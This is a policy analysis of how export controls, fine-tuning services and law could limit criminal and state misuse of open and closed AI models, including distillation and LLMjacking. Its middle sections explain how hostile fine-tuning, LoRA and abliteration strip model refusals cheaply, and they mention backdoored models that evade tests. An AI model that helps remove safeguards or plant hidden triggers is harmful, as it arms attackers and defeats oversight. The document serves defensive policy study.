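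Violations of such an agreement through public release would be unusually easy to detect. A developer cannot publish weights in secret, so each government would know within hours if the other had allowed a release. A secret transfer to a friendly government would be much harder to detect. The agreement also would not stop American or Chinese state hackers, who could use their own countries' models.

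The governments' motives partly overlap. Both say they worry about malicious users, and China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it. But some of their aims conflict. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a source of leverage over countries that depend on Chinese technology, and Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. In July, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reported that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad while Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States.

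A joint ban on publishing frontier weights would probably hurt China more than the United States. The leading American companies sell hosted access and would lose little, while Chinese companies use free weights to win customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with Huawei's approach to telecoms, in which a company gives away one part, sells the rest and profits from customers' dependence. China would presumably want something in return, most obviously access to American chips, which the United States restricts for other reasons.

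There are also suppliers outside the United States and China. Mistral published Large 4 within weeks of the Chinese announcement. If American and Chinese developers withdrew their best open models, Mistral would face little competition. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of the largest models but does not require a licence to publish them. The Japanese company Sakana promotes its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". These companies might accept a ban if their governments insisted, but they have strong commercial reasons to resist one.

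Buyers would also resist a ban, because a country that cannot train its own frontier model has much to lose from one and little say over its terms. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Chinese proposal creates uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen, and that Nvidia is working with AI developers to expand access to open models.

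Copying the Chinese thresholds into European law would not solve this. Large 4 has about half the parameters needed to meet the size test. Mistral trained it on 4,000 chips for about two months, or about 8 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Newer chips could have performed several times as many, but the total would still have been well below the 10²⁶ threshold. The top-ten test is the only one that might have covered Large 4.

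The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose five countries could each publish a sufficiently capable model, and each had a 90 per cent chance of maintaining its ban for a given year. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five bans would hold that year would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. In practice, a government is more likely to abandon its ban once another has done so. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore delay publication until the next supplier caught up. That delay might be worthwhile for a model with exceptional hacking ability, but the agreement could not keep that ability scarce for long unless Europe joined.

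### The argument that denial spreads foreign models

Graylin and Rosenwasser think that controls on American models make matters worse. They argue that the June order showed foreign businesses and governments that Washington could take away an American model overnight. In their view, the prudent response was to use weights that nobody could switch off, and the best of these were Chinese. French President Emmanuel Macron gave a similar warning at the G7 summit that month.

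The original argument does not cover attackers in detail, but it is strongest when extended to them. As legitimate users move to Chinese models, they pay for support, find faults and publish improved versions. That could help the next open model arrive sooner and reduce the capability lag, which is the most time that a control on closed models can gain. Any attackers who also switch move from a service that can monitor their requests and close their accounts to a copy that nobody monitors. The control would then have helped to spread a dangerous capability that it was intended to keep scarce.

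The evidence for this is mixed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. But nearly all of that rise came before the June order, and Chinese models are much cheaper. OpenRouter's customers shop around, and the figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in the short time after Lutnick's letter, although it may well have timed and advertised the release in response to it.

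The best reply is that Chinese developers lack chips rather than customers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tough controls, says Chinese technology founders name export controls, not money or engineers, as the main limit on their progress. Someone who downloads free weights and runs them at home pays the developer nothing, and even paying customers don't help the developer buy chips it cannot legally import. On this view, an American order can push users towards Chinese models without making those models much better.

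Epoch's estimates support the claim that Chinese developers are short of computing power. But FDD wrote before GLM-5.2 and K3, which came within months of the frontier despite the shortage. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that three years of chip controls accelerated Chinese progress by forcing companies to be efficient. The gap did narrow, but we can't tell from that how narrow it would have been if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted.

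So the argument is strong against the June order and much weaker against chip controls. An order that abruptly cuts off hundreds of millions of ordinary users gives them a reason to leave, and gains at most a few months if a comparable open model is on the way. Most customers would have no reason to leave over a published, narrow restriction on one dangerous capability. Another Just Security article takes a similar middle position, arguing that controls on chipmaking equipment impose real costs and delays but probably cannot determine who leads in AI now that developers around the world build on open weights.

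### Controls at selected points

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The controls can help against attackers only if a chokepoint is something attackers need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

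Once a model's weights are published, they are no longer a point at which the law can control access. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face are a weak substitute, because users can pass the files to one another directly. Removing a model from the main sites would make it harder for amateurs to find and reduce the number of businesses that adopt it, but it would hardly hinder an APT group.

Controlling access to computing power is more promising. Most criminals would have to rent the chips to run a large model, and cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to do so. They could also refuse to offer ready-made access to a particularly dangerous open model. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud, and American law plainly applies to Amazon.

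These checks have gaps. A cloud company that rents out bare machines cannot easily tell which model a customer is running, and legitimate businesses routinely rent the 16 or so chips that a trillion-weight model needs. A gang could rent from a provider in a country with no such rule, or use a smaller model that fits on hardware it can buy. A state laboratory with its own data centre would not need to rent. The checks would still make a published model somewhat harder for criminals to use, because they would have to find a careless provider or put a false identity on the account.

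## Fine-tuning of downloaded and closed models

A criminal who has rented enough chips to run a published model may still find that it refuses to help with an attack. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals with little effort and, with much more, can teach the model skills it lacked. For the law, who can supervise the fine-tuning matters more than the technique itself. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do it in private, while a customer of a closed model has to ask the developer to do it on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect what the customer sends.

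### How a small update undoes refusals

Fine-tuning starts with a finished model and a set of examples, typically requests paired with the desired answers. The model gives each word of an answer a probability, based on the request and the words before it. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ)],

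where *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the model gave to word number *t* of the desired answer. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the loss, while a word with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. At each step, the program works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly in that direction.

Suppose a fine-tuning example answers a request the model normally refuses. The opening words of the answer have a low probability because safety training has made an apology far more likely. The later words may have a fairly high probability because the model learned the subject before it was trained to refuse. In that case, much of the loss comes from the first few words, and a small change to the weights is enough to make them likely. Once an answer begins helpfully, the model tends to continue that way.

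Safety training is mostly fine-tuning too, so it is about as shallow as the fine-tuning that undoes it. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the model's underlying capabilities alone. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. People can suppress that direction without further training, a technique called abliteration.

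Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning updates every one of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

*B* has 4,096 rows and a small number of columns, and *A* has that same small number of rows and 4,096 columns. If the number is eight, the two together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the original count.

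LoRA mainly saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the program keeps several running figures for each weight it changes. A model with 1.05 trillion weights would then need 16.8 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 200 H100 chips. With LoRA, the chips mainly have to hold the unchanged weights, so anyone who can run the model already has most of the memory needed to fine-tune it. Renting the 32 chips from Hyperstack, at $64 an hour in total, would cost about $1,500 a day.

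### Removing refusals and adding skill

An attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs examples of a model complying. These examples are easy to write and require no knowledge of weapons or hacking. The altered model will do whatever the original could do but refused to.

Adding skill is harder because the examples have to contain something the model doesn't already know, and somebody has to collect them and check them for accuracy. For hacking, the attacker can instead let the model practise on test systems and reward successful attempts, but building realistic systems also takes expertise.

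OpenAI measured both effects before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe playing the part of an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. That budget is at or above the limit for a criminal syndicate on RAND's scale.

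The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the training did not necessarily lower its scores on general tests.

To make the model better at hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small practice system to find hidden text. They gave it a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version scored higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks in which an intruder has to carry out a series of steps, and none succeeded without hints.

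Most of the failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. The model had never refused any of the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help. Other training and sampling methods added no more than four percentage points.

Biology scores rose more, mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a browser better. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded the model did not reach the "High" risk level in biology or hacking.

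OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues admit that their training set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Still, the hacking result is good evidence that in 2025 fine-tuning alone could not make a model that was mediocre at hacking strong at it, even with money and expertise.

The gpt-oss result is much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026. Gpt-oss lacked the general ability to complete long tasks, and developers have been improving that ability. When a published model can already hack well, an attacker has only the easy part of the work left to do. Wallace and colleagues warned that small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They also estimated that a fine-tuned gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Making that many attempts on a live network would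 probably expose an intruder, but an APT group could make them undetected on its own copy of the target's software.

Many attackers do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

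### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Developers could publish models more safely if refusals were harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences and often report that a defence withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only a few hundred steps when other people attack them.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the defences under equal conditions in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but had lost too much ability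 to be much use. One model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

Every model had at least one weakness that let the harm score rise above 0.74. LoRA, which takes less computing power than changing all the weights, was almost as effective, averaging 0.81 against 0.82. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the share of knowledge questions the model answered correctly from 45 per cent to about 18 per cent, a loss few developers would accept in a model they released.

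Most of the 21 models were small, with eight billion weights or fewer, though preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The harm score also measures how convincing an answer looks rather than whether it would work. The tests still show fairly clearly that refusals do not survive tampering.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a simple filter that looked for suspicious terms. In one version, a small language model then reviewed part of what the filter had caught and restored harmless documents. The stricter version, which skipped this review, removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents.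 The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one. Earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

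The computing for that attack cost very little. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $68 at Hyperstack's price for the older H100 and somewhat more for H200s. Getting the text was a bigger obstacle. The attack used an existing collection that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to assemble good material. A well-funded gang or a state could do that, but it would be too much for the individual hackers in RAND's two lowest classes.

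The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use the information in a relevant document they gave it. They could block this with an additional defence, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. An attacker who has the right document can read it without a model, so the model's help may be modest.

The results come from small models and multiple-choice questions. How thoroughly biology is removed from the training data also seems to matter. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores.

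Filtering training data probably would not work against hackers. Most of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in a few specialised documents, but a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw in a program as to exploit it. A developer that removed this knowledge would also remove much of what programmers pay for. A law requiring filtered training data might therefore help against biological weapons but not against the hacking tools that extortion gangs use.

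### Fine-tuning as a service

Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models without handing over the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that version. Businesses use the service to teach a model their terminology or house style.

The developer of a closed model keeps control of it during and after fine-tuning, and can end the service. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), OpenAI scheduled 17 older models for withdrawal on October 23, along with the versions customers had fine-tuned from them. Z.ai cannot withdraw the derivatives that others have made from downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

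Early fine-tuning services were easy to abuse. In 2023 Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service with ten examples, for less than a dollar. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. The same year, Zhan and colleagues broke the safeguards of the stronger GPT-4 with 340 examples, which a weaker model could write, and reported a success rate of 95 per cent.

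Developers can screen the training examples that customers upload, but Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a customer could disguise harmful data well enough to pass. In 2025, Davies and colleagues described an attack that worked on OpenAI's service even though every training example and every later request was harmless when judged on its own (*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*). A developer therefore has to look for patterns across a customer's whole dataset and all its later requests, which is much harder than filtering examples one at a time.

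The developer of a closed model can also mix safety examples into the customer's data, limit the amount of training, repair the model afterwards and test it before the customer can use it. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences require central control over fine-tuning, so they are of little use once people can download the weights.

One of their experiments suggests how much this control could help. They limited the attack to at most 64 training steps and harmful examples to 2 per cent of the data. A defence called Booster, when tuned for these conditions, cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. It was nearly useless against the full attack. The experiment did not simulate a commercial service, but a developer could impose similar limits on its customers.

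### Whether a modified model is a new item

Export-control law has to decide whether a fine-tuned model counts as the same item as the model it came from. If every modification created a new item, an exporter could escape a control by making a trivial change, but if none did, a harmless translation tool might remain controlled because it was built from a controlled model.

The abandoned entry for closed weights, 4E091, mostly treated modified models as the same item as the original. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, confirms that foreign weights stayed under control after fine-tuning or compression. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* adds that the count of training operations included later fine-tuning but not data collection. This was sensible because a fine-tuned copy keeps nearly all the ability that made the original worth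 controlling.

The entry was much more lenient towards models built on published weights, covering them only if the additional training passed a separate threshold of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A hacking group could have downloaded a model, trained it to write attack code and sent the result abroad without coming near that threshold.

Even without that entry, a model modified for hacking might fall under the older control on intrusion software, which covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate such software. A general-purpose model is hard to fit into that description because its developer designed it for many uses, but a version fine-tuned on attack code fits much better. The draft Chinese ban on AI systems that generate malicious code could apply to such a version for the same reason. Both controls would be difficult to enforce against a hacker who makes and uses the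 model at home and shows it to nobody.

Private licences have been no more effective. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. A licence gives Meta the right to sue, but that right is of little use against a military research institute in China.

### Why computing thresholds miss cheap modifications

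Many AI laws and controls apply only above a certain amount of computation. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that export controls could work because training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips. Fine-tuning doesn't require such clusters, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would also exclude nearly every attacker from the rules.

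As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* therefore took roughly

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Fine-tuning Mistral's Large 4, which uses 49 billion weights at a time, on the same text would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lowest threshold for modified models under 4E091 was nearly 280,000 times higher.

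Even the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study would probably have stayed below the threshold. At $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours of H100 time. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the total would be 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 3 per cent of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would cost about $35 million.

European rules have a similar gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. California's SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning together with that used for the original training, so a modified version of a very large model can stay above the law's computation threshold. But the law's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above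 a set level, which excludes the people who upload uncensored models to Hugging Face.

Legislators could lower the thresholds, but a limit of 10¹⁹ operations would cover a huge number of universities and small companies. They could instead ban the deliberate removal of safeguards, but security researchers do this for good reasons. Özcan and colleagues also cite evidence that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards without noticing, and Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The law would therefore have to depend on intent, for example by punishing people who knowingly supply a modified model for use in crimes. Such a law could help prosecutors after an arrest, but it would hardly stop anyone from making the model.

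### Checks by the company that does the fine-tuning

The law can do more about fine-tuning services, because it can impose duties on the company that runs them. Export controls are not an obvious way to do this, because the customer never receives the weights, so the objections to treating hosted access as an export apply here too. But another part of the US regulations bars Americans from knowingly supporting military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia without a licence, even if they export nothing. Fine-tuning a model for such a user would probably count as support. However, the rule depends on what the company knows, and a company that never checks its customers may know too little for the rule to apply.

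Congress could therefore require developers to verify the identity of anyone who fine-tunes a highly capable model. As with ordinary hosted access, identity checks would not stop an intelligence service, so the developer would also have to test each modified model before the customer can use it. But a skilled attacker might train the model to misbehave only in response to a secret signal, which the test could easily miss. The developer would then have to catch the misuse in later requests, or at least keep the training data so that investigators could examine it after an attack.

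For the most dangerous models, the developer could offer fine-tuning only to organisations it has approved, as Commerce did with access to Mythos in June, or not offer it at all. Ordinary customers would lose little, because most can get what they need by writing clear instructions or fine-tuning a weaker model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead filter sensitive knowledge out of a closed model and give only trusted users access to a separate database that contains it. A vaccine laboratory could then use the information without the developer building it into everyone's model.

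These measures protect only closed models' lead over open ones, which was roughly half a year in 2026 by CAISI's ratings. An attacker satisfied with the best downloadable model can ignore them, since removing that model's refusals costs little and somebody has usually done it already. The measures are still worth having for a closed model that is much better at hacking than any downloadable one, because attackers could otherwise adapt the strongest tool available at the developer's expense.

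## Distillation and bought or stolen access to closed models

A company can distil a closed model without its weights, using only an account to collect the model's answers. A hacker who just wants to use the model also needs an account, so both kinds of access depend heavily on who can get one and what the developer notices afterwards.

### How a model learns from another model's answers

The distiller starts with a model it has trained or downloaded and a large set of prompts on the skills it wants, such as programming. It sends the prompts to the closed model, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. The loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the distiller's model learns to give a high probability to the words in the closed model's answers.

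A company that distils its own model has an advantage, because it can see the probability of every possible next word. Suppose the larger model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The training program can then minimise

*L* = −(0.6 log *p*₁ + 0.3 log *p*₂ + 0.1 log *p*₃),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the smaller model's probabilities for the same words. The loss is lowest when the two models agree on all three. A customer normally sees only the word that the model picked, and would have to repeat the prompt many times to learn that the second word was half as likely as the first. An outside distiller therefore needs far more answers to learn the same thing.

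Distillers can also use a closed model in less direct ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that they use Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training program rewards success. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gave DeepSeek's own model examples of reasoning to copy.

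Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. Style and ways of setting out a problem appear in almost every answer, so the weaker model learns them quickly. Programming and mathematics also transfer well, because the distiller can run the code or check the result and discard the failures. Factual knowledge transfers only where the distiller's prompts happened to ask for it. Long tasks are harder because the weaker model makes mistakes that the stronger one never made, so the stronger model's answers contain no examples of how to fix them. Even so, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

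Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because the distiller can delete refusals from the training data. But Claude's safeguards should also keep most working attacks out of that data, so a hacker who uses the distilled model would benefit mainly from its general programming skill.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might have in a few weeks, so a limit on individual accounts would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

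OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, saying that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as quoted in Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Google reported even larger campaigns against its own models, some with more than 100 million prompts, according to the technology site Techzine.

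On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a joint advisory. In it they named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table shows Anthropic's figures alongside the advisory's list of targets, as given in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

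| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | American models named in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Versions of Claude and Gemini |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | Claude and GPT-5 |
| StepFun | – | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 |
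| Z.ai | – | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

The agencies' account draws partly on the companies' own. It cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, and some of its most striking details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post. News reports of the advisory therefore partly repeat Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China. Anthropic says it made its attributions with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and what other companies had seen, but its post does not include the records.

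The advisory makes a weaker claim about the Chinese state, saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that it did.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). Beijing had given its fullest reply in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's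 Question*, 2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the weaker claim that distillation was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. The public evidence fits his claim better.

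Billions of tokens are a small share of a large model's training data. Even the small research models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens. The distilled answers therefore cannot have replaced most of the training. They could still matter a great deal near the end, when developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to train a model to reason and use tools.

Release dates also limit what distillation can explain. The advisory says that DeepSeek used American models to train V3 and R1, but its list of those models includes GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek first published R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies' criticism of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek said it cost to train V3 is stronger, since that figure leaves out the cost of acquiring data, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no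 independent estimate.

Moonshot's use of Fable 5 has a similar limit. Because the Commerce Department's order kept Fable off sale for much of June, Moonshot had only about 18 days of ordinary access to it before releasing K3 on July 16. In that time, a well-organised distiller could collect millions of answers and use them to refine a nearly finished model, but could not build a model of 2.8 trillion weights from them. However, the advisory says Moonshot had been distilling other American models since mid-2025.

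The ministry's best argument was that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. MiniMax's 24-hour switch weakens this argument, if Anthropic is right about it. The ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but it defended distillation as common practice, which makes the denial harder to believe.

Nobody has published an estimate of how far Chinese models would fall behind if they weren't trained on answers from American models. The size of that lag affects what criminals can obtain as well as what states can, because all six companies have published open-weight models. If distillation shortens the lag by two months, anyone with an internet connection gets the resulting abilities two months earlier.

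### False names and resellers

Using a closed model takes less work than distilling it, and some companies that the US government distrusts can buy access openly. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but American law did not forbid the sales. Google allows such customers under terms that ban distillation, and OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

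Those who cannot buy access openly can use what the advisory calls "transfer stations", resellers that hold many accounts and pass their customers' requests through them, usually for much less than the official price. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found them selling access to Claude openly on the shopping site Taobao, GitHub and Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

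Some of these accounts cost the reseller almost nothing. A Google Cloud summary from May describes software that registers accounts automatically and moves from one free trial to the next. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) adds that criminals resell free credits alongside accounts they have hijacked.

### Stolen accounts and hijacked servers

Other sellers steal the account access they sell. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a growing underground trade in logins for Claude, Gemini and AI programming tools. Average prices more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US's coverage of the report. Since the number of sellers also grew sharply, demand must have grown even faster.

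Even so, stolen access was cheap. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Google's analysts found discounts of up to 97 per cent, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the developer closed the account.

A key stolen from a company is worth much more than a personal login because the company pays for whatever the thief uses. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a service called Jet Night that sold unlimited access for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. RAND expects a criminal syndicate to spend at most about that much on an entire operation.

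Jet Night's customers had outages, probably because victims kept discovering the thefts and cancelling the keys. Usage limits also help. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed the account down. Many of the requests seemed to come from the thief's own customers.

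In all these cases the developer's filters still apply to the thief's requests. An attacker can avoid them by hijacking a cloud server and running an open-weight model on it. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a hacking group linked to China, does this to escape the monitoring on commercial services. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another intruder, who got into a company's Google Cloud account with an access token a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder created a second account to keep its access, applied in the victim's name for a larger allowance of Nvidia chips, and ran several big machines at the victim's expense.

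Identity checks on people who rent chips would not have stopped either of them, because the cloud company had already checked the victim. This is a serious weakness in one of the more promising ways to keep published models from criminals.

### Contracts, fraud and trade secrets

A developer's quickest remedy against a distiller is its terms of service, which let it close an account as soon as it suspects a breach, without going to court. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June over suspected distillation. A developer could also sue, which is realistic against a Singapore subsidiary with a bank account but not against a laboratory in China that used false names, because the developer would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then collect the money from a company with few assets abroad. Contract law doesn't help against someone using a stolen login, because that person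 never agreed to the terms.

Criminal law covers the thief much more clearly. Using a stolen key is unauthorised access to a computer, and opening thousands of accounts under false names may be fraud. But the people responsible are hard to find and arrest. Prosecutors would do better to pursue the resellers, who have to advertise and collect payments. Closing Jet Night would cut off all its subscribers until they found another supplier.

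Trade-secret law is less certain. American law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A distiller that used an honest account could argue that it had only studied a product on sale. One that ran 25,000 fraudulent accounts would have a weaker defence, but the developer would still have to show that collecting answers it sells to the public amounts to taking a secret. A federal appeals court accepted a similar claim in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), where a rival had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The model's hidden reasoning might be an easier case, since the developer withholds it.

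The White House has adopted much the same distinction, though the courts do not have to follow it. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but calls it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or in breach of the developer's terms.

### Sanctions and bills

The government can impose sanctions without first winning a lawsuit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation in July, and in September he said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Entity List is a BIS list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Adding Moonshot to the list would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it might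 not stop Moonshot from using Claude, because it is unclear whether hosted access is an export. The Treasury can go further and forbid Americans to do any business with a company.

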